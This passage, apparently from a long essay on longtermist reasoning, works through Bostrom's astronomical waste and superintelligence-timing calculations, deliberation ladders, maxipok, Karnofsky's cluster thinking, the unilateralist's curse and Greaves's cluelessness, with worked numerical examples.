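He also gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. With 10^10 biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and speeding up technology enough to bring colonization forward by one second would add more than ten trillion lives. Few charities could do as much good, so a utilitarian seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

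But Bostrom argues that the risk of humanity never colonizing space matters far more than the delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the timing of colonization by years or decades at most. He says that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

He does not print the calculation, but a simple version reproduces the figure. Let v be the value of one year of a fully colonized supercluster, and T the number of years it could last. A delay of d years costs v × d. Raising the probability of colonization by Δp gains Δp × v × T. The two are equal when

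d = Δp × T.

If T is a billion years and Δp is 0.01, the break-even delay d is 10 million years. The true break-even delay is somewhat longer, because a delay loses nothing if colonization was never going to happen.

The value v no longer appears in the last formula, so the choice between speed and safety is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10^38 people or only 10^23. The enormous population estimates are meant to show that the distant future outweighs other causes. The preference for safety depends on how short any realistic delay is compared with the time available, so rejecting simulated minds does not affect that preference.

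The same formula shows when haste becomes harmful. Suppose a policy would bring colonization forward by ten years but add a one-in-a-million chance that it never happens. The policy gains 10v and loses 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 × v = 1,000v, so it does a hundred times as much harm as good. If it had no effect on risk, it would still be worth 10v, but it would be a lower priority than safety. So a utilitarian who wants to slow a technology down needs some evidence that going faster is dangerous, although very weak evidence would be enough.

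Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually apply it to the loss from extinction. This may be because the second half of his argument was much more influential than the first.

Bostrom claims that the conclusion would survive some discounting of future value, but it would survive only a tiny discount rate. At 1 percent a year, an endless future is worth only about 100 times its first year. T is then effectively 100, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. He notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods, so he makes no mistake by his own standard, and the disagreement is about which standard to use.

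### If only existing people count

Some people hold the "person-affecting" view that only the interests of people who already exist or will exist anyway matter. On this view, nobody has a reason to create extra people just because they would be happy, so the 10^38 missing lives are not a loss to anyone.

Bostrom considers this reply in the same paper. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from colonization, then sudden extinction is bad because it takes about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people (the population when he wrote), or 240 billion years in total. That would be a terrible disaster, but he puts it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

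He adds that some people now alive might benefit if medicine learns to halt aging in time. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent, and the benefit could be enormous. A person-affecting utilitarian then has strong reasons to want both safety and speed. Speed matters because people who die of old age before the technology arrives will get nothing from it.

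More than twenty years later, Bostrom develops this standpoint in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient, but so will the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might develop treatments for most of what kills them.

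The simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The model also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, and Bostrom acknowledges that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

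The simple model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom's later models let people wait while researchers reduce the risk, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because people need not wait long if it improves very fast and gain little by waiting if it hardly improves at all.

A rough calculation shows how much the standard of value matters here. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level every year. After one year the risk is 45 percent, so the chance of success has risen from 50 to 55 percent, a proportional gain of a tenth. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as this proportional gain is larger than the share of the benefit lost to the delay. For existing people with 40 years left, that share is the one-in-40 chance of dying that year. For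 someone who counts all future lives over a billion years, it is one in a billion, plus any chance that something else wipes out humanity during the delay.

| What counts | Share of the prize lost per year of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing people's years of life | 1 in 40 | about 9 years | about 19% |
| All future lives, with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 1 in 1,000 | about 38 years | about 0.9% |
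| All future lives, with no other danger | 1 in a billion | about 170 years | about 1 in 100 million |

The middle row assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove the other dangers. All three rows use the same assumptions about how fast the technology becomes safer, and the large gap between the first and last rows comes from whose lives count. The narrower definition of a crucial consideration does not cover this gap, because the two standards use the same facts and probabilities about the technology.

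Bostrom's more detailed models favor reaching artificial general intelligence quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. He expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the actual system. He also notes that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) does not retract the 2003 paper. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2026 paper, Bostrom writes that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that it may be one component of a more plausible view. According to the paper's introductory note, he had planned to analyze the question from the standpoint of existential risk as well, but set that aside for later work that "might never get done."

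Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician strongly influenced by Bostrom's earlier writing, finds this inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since policymakers may take the calculations as advice. He also argues that the calculations leave out what existing people want. Many care about future generations, and few would accept a substantial risk of dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. Finally, he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never raises the issue of consent.

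The point about what people want is serious even on the paper's own terms. If existing people's interests are what matter, it is odd to leave out their wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom considers people's concern for one another, which he thinks roughly cancels out between young and old, but mentions preferences about future generations only in passing. The demand for consent is a different kind of challenge because it could rule out a launch that every expected-value calculation favored. It too is therefore a crucial consideration only in the informal sense.

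### Insects and subroutines

Bostrom also defines a "crucial consideration component" as an argument, idea or piece of data that is not a crucial consideration by itself but has a substantial probability of playing a central role in one. He describes it as the kind of thing that looks intriguing, though he is not sure what to make of it.

The possibility that insects are sentient is one example. There are so many insects that if they can feel anything, the effects of human policies on them might outweigh the effects on people and farm animals. Suppose there are a billion insects for every person and a 1 percent chance that they are sentient, and that a sentient insect counts for a thousandth as much as a human. Then insects have an expected weight of 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10,000 humans for each living person. Bostrom claims only that the question is open and could have a big effect,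 not that insects matter this much.

Even if we were certain that insects are sentient, we wouldn't know whether to want more of them, because we don't know whether a typical insect's life contains more good than bad. So sentience alone is probably only a component of a crucial consideration, and it would take both facts to overturn, say, a policy on land use. Some conclusions don't require settling both questions. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom favored research into insecticides that are less likely to cause suffering. He thought this was worth some effort despite the uncertainty because the number of animals is so large, and nobody is likely to do it except for ethical reasons.

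Some AI systems contain many smaller programs, or subroutines, including ones that learn from reward and penalty. Bostrom suggests that some of these might also have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. A large system could run them a huge number of times, so they too might outweigh everything else. It is even less clear how to help subroutines than insects, because biologists can watch an insect avoid injury, but nobody knows what would count as harming a subroutine.

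A utilitarian who already cares about all sentient beings can treat both cases as factual discoveries and keep the same standard, but someone who has only cared about humans would have to change their standard first.

### How macrostrategy researchers look for them

Bostrom told an audience in 2014 that he did this kind of work to find and assemble missing crucial considerations. 80,000 Hours estimates that only dozens of people now do dedicated macrostrategy research related to AI. Some describe in detail how a critical period might unfold, some look for large problems that few people work on, and others compare well-known problems or ask what a good future would contain.

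One of Bostrom's methods is to ask whether the world should want more or less of some broad quantity, such as the speed of progress in a field, leaving aside at first whether anyone could change it. The answer can serve as what he calls a signpost. For a signpost to be good, people must be able to tell whether an action increases the quantity, and there must be strong reason to think that the increase is good. The number of people in a room would be a poor signpost because, although it is easy to count, it is hard to say why a larger number would be better.

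Crucial considerations can overturn even familiar goals. Preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes could do more harm than good, because a small one might lead people to build safeguards that later protect them from a much larger one. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The main effect might be to speed up AI slightly, which may make the world worse in expectation if faster AI is dangerous. The reasoning is valid, but it is hard to see how the secretary should act on it, because the effect is tiny and whether it is good or bad depends on a disputed view about AI.

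In the 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, Bostrom applied the method to possible grants. He considered the parts of bioengineering separately because he thought medical technology probably reduces existential risk while gene synthesis probably raises it. Funding a safe part might also lead other funders to move their money to a dangerous one. He argued that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would be good overall, even if faster development were bad, because the safety field was so much smaller. For example, if 100 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, the safety field would double while development grew by 1 percent.

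### Better decisions or just different ones

80,000 Hours says macrostrategy research has a track record of influence. Bostrom and Carl Shulman did early work on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and the AI company Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng helped start the field of wild animal welfare. Researchers have also widened the range of AI risks that people work on to include engineered pandemics and the gradual loss of human control over society. 80,000 Hours says these developments "feel robustly valuable," which fairly describes the evidence. These examples show that researchers changed what people pay attention to, but whether the changes were improvements depends on whether the underlying arguments are right.

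The guide itself includes a counterexample to judging macrostrategy by its influence, and it is one of the most influential works in the field. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted imminent global famine. President Nixon signed a law creating a commission on population growth. Many Indian states made sterilization a condition of getting water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and China later adopted its one-child policy. Ehrlich's argument met the informal definition of a crucial consideration, since governments that accepted it changed their priorities. But his fears proved wildly exaggerated, and the measures did a great deal of harm.

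Some discoveries can pass the stricter test of measured results. When Ord compared health programs in poor countries, researchers could measure how much illness and death each program prevented, so a donor who moved money to a better one could point to the results. Donors can't do this for reductions in existential risk, because nobody can observe how many catastrophes would otherwise have happened.

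One kind of improvement does not depend on outcomes. A utilitarian who rejects discounting and puts speed ahead of safety is mistaken by their own standard, and the arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste* is enough to show it, provided that people today can affect the risk at all. Correcting that mistake is progress, but checking an argument's logic does not protect anyone from a false premise. Ehrlich's premise was at least a prediction about the near future, so events could refute it, although governments had already acted on it by then.

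## What to do when further arguments keep reversing the conclusion

Anyone who changes course because of a crucial consideration, as governments did after Ehrlich's warning, may find that the next one points the other way. Bostrom uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a sequence of crucial considerations that point in opposing directions on one subgoal.

Bostrom's comic example is about whether to vote. A citizen decides to vote for the better candidate, then reflects that one vote will almost certainly make no difference. But a president affects millions of lives, so even one chance in several million of deciding the result seems a good enough reason to vote. However, if the election is that close, about half the voters are choosing the wrong candidate. Either the candidates are almost equally good or voters are poor judges, and the citizen may be no better a judge than the rest. The reasoning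 on his slides continues to a tenth step, where the citizen stays at home partly because friends may admire the explanation, followed by an eleventh step that is left blank.

### The nanotechnology ladder

The serious example is about whether to increase funding for research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale. Parts of the example go back to the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. The slides call the technology "X-Tech" because the same steps could apply to other technologies with large benefits and dangers.

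1. Fund it. Nanotechnology could improve medicine and manufacturing and provide clean energy.
2. Don't fund it. It could also lead to new weapons of mass destruction, and these might cause an existential catastrophe.
3. Fund it. If the technology is possible, somebody will develop it sooner or later, so holding back only ensures that irresponsible people get there first.
4. Don't add funding. The responsible people are already ahead, and more money would just bring the danger closer and leave less time to prepare.
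5. Fund it as heavily as possible. Hardly anyone is preparing, and serious preparation will begin only once a massive project is under way. A project that starts sooner begins from a lower level of technology and takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare.
6. Oppose extra funding. Superintelligence or universal surveillance could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, but nanotechnology would not reduce the dangers of either.
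7. Don't oppose it. A small group can hardly change national funding, and by trying it would antagonize the scientists it needs to work with on safeguards.

Steps 4 and 5 can start from the same timetable. Suppose a project that begins today takes 30 years, while one that begins in 15 years takes 20. The technology arrives in year 30 or year 35. If people are already preparing, the later start gives them five more years to prepare. If they begin preparing only when the project begins, it gives them ten fewer. The verdict therefore depends on when institutions start preparing, and historians could look for evidence on that.

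The last two steps conflict less than they seem to. Step 6 is about how much funding would be best for the world, and step 7 is about how a small group should use its influence. Someone could accept both by wishing for less funding without campaigning for it. Some apparent reversals on a ladder come from a change of question, and it helps to notice this before giving up on an answer.

### Why the verdict keeps changing

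Bostrom thinks ladders are especially likely when someone tries to be a thorough utilitarian. One possible reason is lack of experience. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family, a successful career and some leisure, with plenty of feedback on what works. Evolution may also have fitted human desires to things people can get. Nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilization for billions of years, and most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in that unfamiliar future.

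The goal itself may also be hard to understand. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinite happiness and infinite suffering whatever anyone does. A utilitarian then needs a way to compare infinite totals before saying that any action makes a difference.

Or humanity may be approaching a pivotal period, such as the arrival of superintelligence. People might be close enough to begin to see what will shape the long-term future, but too far away to know what to do about it. Finally, researchers may have only recently found some of the reasoning tools that reveal crucial considerations, and may not have finished applying them.

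If new tools are the main cause of the reversals, discoveries should become rarer as researchers exhaust those tools, and someone who waits may reach a stable conclusion. If the main cause is lack of feedback, the reversals could continue for as long as the results can't be observed. A commenter on Bostrom's talk suggests tracking discoveries over time, since a lack of large course corrections would be some evidence that few discoveries remain. That evidence would be weak, because researchers might just have stopped looking in new places.

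The same reader adds a psychological explanation. People are good at choosing among slot machines that pay out independently, where a gambler can find a good machine and keep playing it. Large-scale planning is more like playing machines where the result from one can change whether the others pay out or cost money.

### A rough evaluation, as in chess

Chess players can't follow every line of play to the end, because the number of possible sequences grows too fast. A chess program therefore calculates some number of moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula, an evaluation function:

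score = c₁ × material + c₂ × mobility + c₃ × king safety + c₄ × center control + …

The weights c₁, c₂ and so on reflect how much each feature usually matters. Economists do something similar when they judge a policy by its effects on GDP, employment, equality and the environment. They need only think that the total is a usable approximation of moral goodness.

Bostrom proposes that utilitarians maximize the probability of an OK outcome, a rule he calls "maxipok." An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, so the rule favors the action with the lowest probability of such a catastrophe. A planner applying the rule to nanotechnology could ignore the medical and industrial benefits in step 1, except where they affect that probability.

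Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, and Bostrom describes two ways it can go wrong. It treats all existential catastrophes alike, although a future full of extreme suffering would be far worse than extinction. Someone who feared such a future might accept a slightly higher total risk of catastrophe to make it less likely. Maxipok also treats all OK outcomes alike. Suppose one policy gives a 90 percent chance of a future worth 100, another gives an 89 percent chance of a future worth 120, and failure is worth 0 in both cases. Maxipok favors the first policy, although its expected value is 90 and the second policy's is about 107.

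People also can't observe the probability of existential catastrophe, so Bostrom guides them with more concrete signposts, which he marks as good or bad. Besides the technologies he wanted to speed up or slow down, he wanted more international cooperation and faster growth of the effective altruism movement. He also hoped the leading AI project would be many years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures.

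A signpost fails if its direction depends on another uncertain fact. Bostrom wanted slower progress in computer hardware because he worried about AI, but he acknowledged that someone who expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity soon might want to try AI as early as possible. A long lead for one AI project is good only if the project uses the time to be careful. Other signposts have a fairly certain direction, but progress on them is hard to recognize. More wisdom would almost certainly be good, yet it is difficult to say whether a particular grant would produce any.

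The comparison with chess is weakest on how to set the weights. Chess masters learned from many games which features of a position lead to victory, and a program can refine the weights by playing many more. Humanity has only one history and nobody knows how it will end, so the weights in a civilization's evaluation function must come largely from the kind of speculative reasoning that the function was meant to cut short.

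### Bostrom's partial remedies

Bostrom says that he has no crisp answer for people who suspect that crucial considerations remain undiscovered. He suggests that they avoid acting hastily, above all in ways they can't undo, and that they invest in more analysis. They could also give more weight to near-term and convenient aims. Someone with both egoistic and altruistic aims, whose altruistic reasoning keeps reversing, might follow the egoistic aims until that reasoning settles down. A drawback is that this gives selfish people a motive to find altruism confusing.

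Another suggestion, the moral parliament, is meant for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They assign a probability to each theory and imagine a parliament where each has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates argue, compromise and trade votes, and the person follows the parliament's decision. Suppose someone gives 40 percent to a theory that counts all future lives equally, 35 percent to one that puts living people first, and 25 percent to one that puts animals first. No theory has a majority, so the delegates for future lives might support a cheap reform of farming in return for the animal delegates' votes for pandemic research. The person can then reach a decision without working out how much an animal's life is worth relative to a future person's.

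The parliament can also limit the damage when new arguments keep reversing what a single theory recommends. If the 40 delegates for future lives keep changing sides on nanotechnology, the other 60 need not follow. But the parliament doesn't help those 40 decide how to vote, and the metaphor doesn't specify the rules of bargaining.

He also recommends building civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely, which means improving how people use their powers more than adding to those powers. He calls this vague and admits that some further consideration could overturn it. Still, it would be useful at most steps of the nanotechnology ladder. A society that deliberated better would be more likely to find out who was ahead, whether preparation waits for a large project, and which technology should come first. This makes it safer than any policy that is right only if step 5 is the last step.

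### How much to trust the latest verdict

Bostrom also says that a new argument should probably change expected values less than first seems warranted, because new crucial considerations turn up so often. His slides mention quiescence search, which chess programs use to avoid scoring a position in the middle of an exchange. A player whose queen has just taken a pawn seems to be a pawn ahead, even if the opponent is about to take the queen.

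A simple calculation, which is not his, illustrates the size of the correction. Suppose an argument makes a project look worth 100, and there are n further arguments that nobody has considered yet. Each has probability p of reversing the verdict, which turns +100 into −100 or −100 back into +100, and the reversals are independent. On average, one further argument multiplies the value by

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p,

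so n of them multiply it by (1 − 2p)^n. With p = 0.3 and n = 3, this is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. Only 6.4 percent of the apparent value remains, and the chance that the final verdict will agree with the present one is about 53 percent. If the project also had an undisputed cost of 10, it would no longer be worth doing.

Much of this shrinkage comes from assuming that the arguments are independent. On the nanotechnology ladder, steps 3 and 6 both rely on the claim that somebody will eventually develop any useful technology, so a good reason to doubt that claim would weaken both. Suppose three further arguments all depend on one premise that has a 30 percent chance of being true, and each reverses the verdict if it is. Each argument still has a 30 percent chance of reversing the verdict, but either all three do or none does. Three reversals have the same effect as one, so the project keeps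 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, or 40 percent, of its value. With two such arguments, the reversals would cancel out and the project would keep its full value.

Every reversal in the formula is also complete, but real arguments vary in strength. If researchers tend to find the biggest considerations first, later ones should matter less. Nobody knows n or p, although a long record of reversals in a field is a reason to suspect that p is high there.

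People sometimes respond to a ladder by trying to guess the next step and acting on it in advance. A rational agent can't do this, because its present belief must already equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. For a hypothesis h and a possible piece of evidence e,

P(h) = P(e) × P(h | e) + P(not e) × P(h | not e).

The same holds for expected values. In the example with independent reversals, the project is now worth 6.4. After one more argument, with two still to come, it will be worth 16 if the verdict stands and −16 if it is reversed. The average of these, weighted by probability, is the current value: 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 16 = 6.4. The estimate is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger. People can expect their estimate to change, perhaps by a lot, as long as the expected change is zero. Someone who says "I favor funding now, but I expect the next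 argument to turn me against it" therefore has a reason to favor funding less today.

### One long argument or many separate ones

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that a discount factor can make speculative reasoning safe. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes two styles of reasoning. A sequence thinker builds one model of the world, makes a best guess about each question in it, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker considers what several perspectives imply about the decision, then weighs them, limiting the influence of any that is very uncertain.

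Karnofsky imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might make space colonization more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then discounts both estimates. She halves the vaccine estimate twice, leaving a quarter. She cuts the space estimate by 95 percent for its speculative numbers, then by 75 percent for doubts about the organization, 80 percent because experts prefer the vaccine charity, and another 95 percent because charities like it have a weaker record, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and *Astronomical Waste* gives numbers large enough for it to win even after discounts like these. The cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one shaky point in favor of the space charity, against several firmer points in favor of vaccines.

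One of Karnofsky's reasons is that a long argument can fail at a single step. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, with ten propositions he thought were each 50 to 80 percent likely. At 65 percent each, all ten hold about 1.3 percent of the time. If the probability of one proposition should have been one in 100,000, that result is 65,000 times too high. Karnofsky also considers someone who is drunk and has an argument for jumping from a height. Any discount this person applies to the argument will come from the same impaired judgment, so an absolute limit on strange conclusions is safer.

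Someone applying cluster thinking to nanotechnology would ask what arms control specialists believe, how earlier crash programs turned out, and whether ordinary morality permits rushing to develop a weapon so that people will start to prepare for it. If these perspectives all counted against step 5, the decision wouldn't have to change whenever someone thought of another step.

In the comments, Robert Wiblin imagined a discovery that the universe is 10²² times larger than we thought. If space colonization already had the top score of 5 out of 5, the discovery would change nothing. He suspected that cluster thinkers fail less often, but that their failures are concentrated where the stakes are highest. Karnofsky disagreed that cluster thinking improves the typical result but worsens the average one. Nick Beckstead described weighing several perspectives on an action: it would be weird, rude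 and against company policy, and it might cause a nuclear meltdown. A good method should let the last perspective decide, however uncertain it is. He also worried that someone who loses one of ten arguments will carelessly fall back on the other nine.

The meltdown case is a serious problem for anyone trying to avoid large-scale errors, because a cap on uncertain arguments ignores the size of the stakes. But the cap has different effects depending on what the argument recommends. The meltdown warning is an argument for refraining from something, whereas the person on the ledge has an argument for a drastic act. A reasonable compromise would be to require much less certainty for a delay or an investigation than for an irreversible step. This works only where delay is fairly safe, and it may not be, as Bostrom's rocket illustrates.

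Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces ideas that conventional opinion would suppress, but he thinks cluster thinking is better for the final choice among options. He had himself resisted some longtermist views about global catastrophic risks and later found them better researched than they had looked.

### Arguments too persuasive to trust

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first posted in 2013. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and wrote a book claiming that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. Since at least some of them had to be wrong, he concluded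 that he was gullible about ancient history, and he has since accepted what professors of archaeology believe.

The reasoning is sound as probability theory. Suppose a strange theory has a 1 percent chance of being true, and that true theories of its kind come with a convincing case 90 percent of the time and false ones 9 percent of the time. Hearing a convincing case then raises the chance to about 9 percent. If clever people can make a convincing case for false theories 90 percent of the time too, the chance stays at 1 percent. Alexander applies this mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he trusts his own reason in most other cases. He thinks most people have good reason to resist arguments more widely, because anyone could talk them into anything.

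Alexander's remedy works well for archaeology because archaeologists can check a theory against what they dig up. It helps less with the nanotechnology ladder. Nobody has a record of correct judgments about which civilization-changing technology should come first, so a person who distrusts their own judgment has no obvious authority to defer to. Alexander also writes that people who never acquire the habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

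### When anyone can act alone

A cautious person deciding alone can still be part of a reckless group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where several people can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want to serve the common good, but their estimates of the action's effect differ. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

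In the model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it as V plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. When V is negative, the chance that at least one person wrongly thinks the action is good is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 percent chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50 percent with four people and about 97 percent with 20, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased toward action.

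The paper's clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. A ladder of reversing arguments can create the same situation. If five laboratories work through the nanotechnology arguments and stop at different steps, the one that stops at step 5 starts a crash program, whatever the other four conclude.

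Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They can do this by sharing information, voting, or requiring a higher estimate before acting. If the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each person in a group of two should act only when their own estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only when it is above 1. People can do all of this without adopting the majority's beliefs, and the paper's slogan for the version where they defer to the group is "comply in action, defy in thought."

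The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something good, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. A veto may still be worth having. On the submarine B-59, Arkhipov could stop the torpedo alone, but the three officers would have fired it if they had decided by majority vote. A bias toward refusal is useful when a wrong action would be far worse than a wrong refusal.

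Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle of conformity might have done harm in the past, since many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. But they add that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that the unilateralist's curse could be real even if strong pressure to conform has usually outweighed it. Hornbein (2020) objects in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that people already face ridicule, lost funding and sometimes prison for acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. Hornbein's examples of good unilateralists include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery.

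Schindler and Tubman don't count against the model, because they opposed people with different aims, and the curse arises among people who share an aim but disagree about the facts. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, is a better example for Hornbein, because the other doctors presumably also wanted their patients to live.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains when the warning applies. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think worthless, since the market will remove the bad ones. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare and extreme risks, badly regulated areas and new technologies, where no later stage will catch the mistake. His example is experiments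 on flu viruses, whose defenders relied on reviews designed for ordinary research. This seems the right scope for the principle, which would then not apply to Semmelweis.

### Refusing to believe and refusing to act

Semmelweis's colleagues could have tested his idea on one ward for a month with almost no effort or expense. By refusing, they missed a crucial argument, even if they had good reason to doubt his theory of why it worked.

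A law student commenting on Alexander's essay describes a case with the opposite lesson, *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. Nearly everyone involved had what seemed to be excellent scientific and legal arguments. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons, and the student wonders whether he was just lucky. The policy required officials to permanently harm people without their consent because of a theory about later generations. Karnofsky's rule that worse means require a more robust case for the ends would have stopped the officials even if nobody could refute the arguments for the policy.

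So it can be prudent to refuse to act on an argument when acting would be costly and hard to reverse, even if nobody can find the flaw. Refusing to examine the argument is much harder to justify. Alexander says that he would not admit even the slightest possibility that a rival theory of the Bronze Age was right, which does him no harm because archaeologists will examine the theory for him. A government that treated every warning about a new technology this way would have nobody to examine the warnings for it. Karnofsky at least says what would change his mind, namely work that makes an argument less uncertain and support from unrelated kinds of evidence. Following Karnofsky, a research agency would turn down the crash program in step 5 and pay someone to find out whether past preparations for dangerous technologies really did begin only once there was a large project.

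Sometimes there is no time for such a study. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, whose case Bostrom and colleagues describe, realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he reasoned that German scientists were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues what he had realized, which set off the British bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project but left after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. By then he could not take back what he had told his colleagues.

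## Whether undiscovered considerations leave us unable to choose

Rotblat could say afterward what he had misjudged, but longtermists also have to worry about considerations nobody has thought of yet. If one of these could easily reverse the case for any plan, it is hard to see how anyone could justify saying that a plan will improve the long-term future. Nobody would then have wisdom in the sense of an ability to avoid large-scale errors. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad.

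### When unknown effects cancel

Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* (2016) begins with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when they both get home and delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough for a different sperm to fertilize the egg. A different child is then born and has different descendants, so the effects keep spreading for thousands of years. Together, these effects almost certainly matter more than one safe crossing.

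These effects don't actually cancel out. If each of n independent effects adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total is typically about √n units from zero, which is 10 units for 100 effects and 1,000 for a million. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old lady leads to a better history than walking past her.

These long-run effects do cancel in expectation, though. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. If each story has probability q and the dictator would do harm D, they contribute −qD + qD = 0 to the difference in expected value, leaving only the benefit to her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it doesn't prevent us from choosing.

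The argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Applied without limits, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single color could give red a probability of 1/2 by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or 1/10 by listing ten colors. Greaves accepts this but thinks some restricted version must be right, since people rely on something like it whenever they interpret a medical trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

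Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects will systematically tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents the deaths of young children. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial. Foreign-funded health services might also make citizens less likely to demand good services from their own governments. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation are not symmetrical, so we aren't justified in treating them as exactly equal. The same is true of most of the steps on Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder.

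### A range in place of a number

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this mixed, a rational person should have imprecise credences, meaning a range of probabilities instead of a single number. More exactly, a set of probability functions represents the person's beliefs, and the person has no reason to pick one over the others.

Suppose a foundation could fund faster gene synthesis. The project would be worth +50 if it helped defenders against disease more than attackers, and −50 if it helped attackers more. Not funding it counts as 0. If p is the probability of the good case, the expected value is

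50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50.

Suppose too that the evidence rules out any p below 45 percent or above 58 percent but doesn't favor any number in between. The expected value then runs from −5 to +8. Without misreading the evidence, a planner could settle on 52 percent and fund the project for an expected gain of 2, or settle on 49 percent and refuse it to avoid an expected loss of 1.

The two options are not tied. A small bonus would break a tie, but adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 to the project would only shift its range to −4 to +9, and the planner still could not say which option is better.

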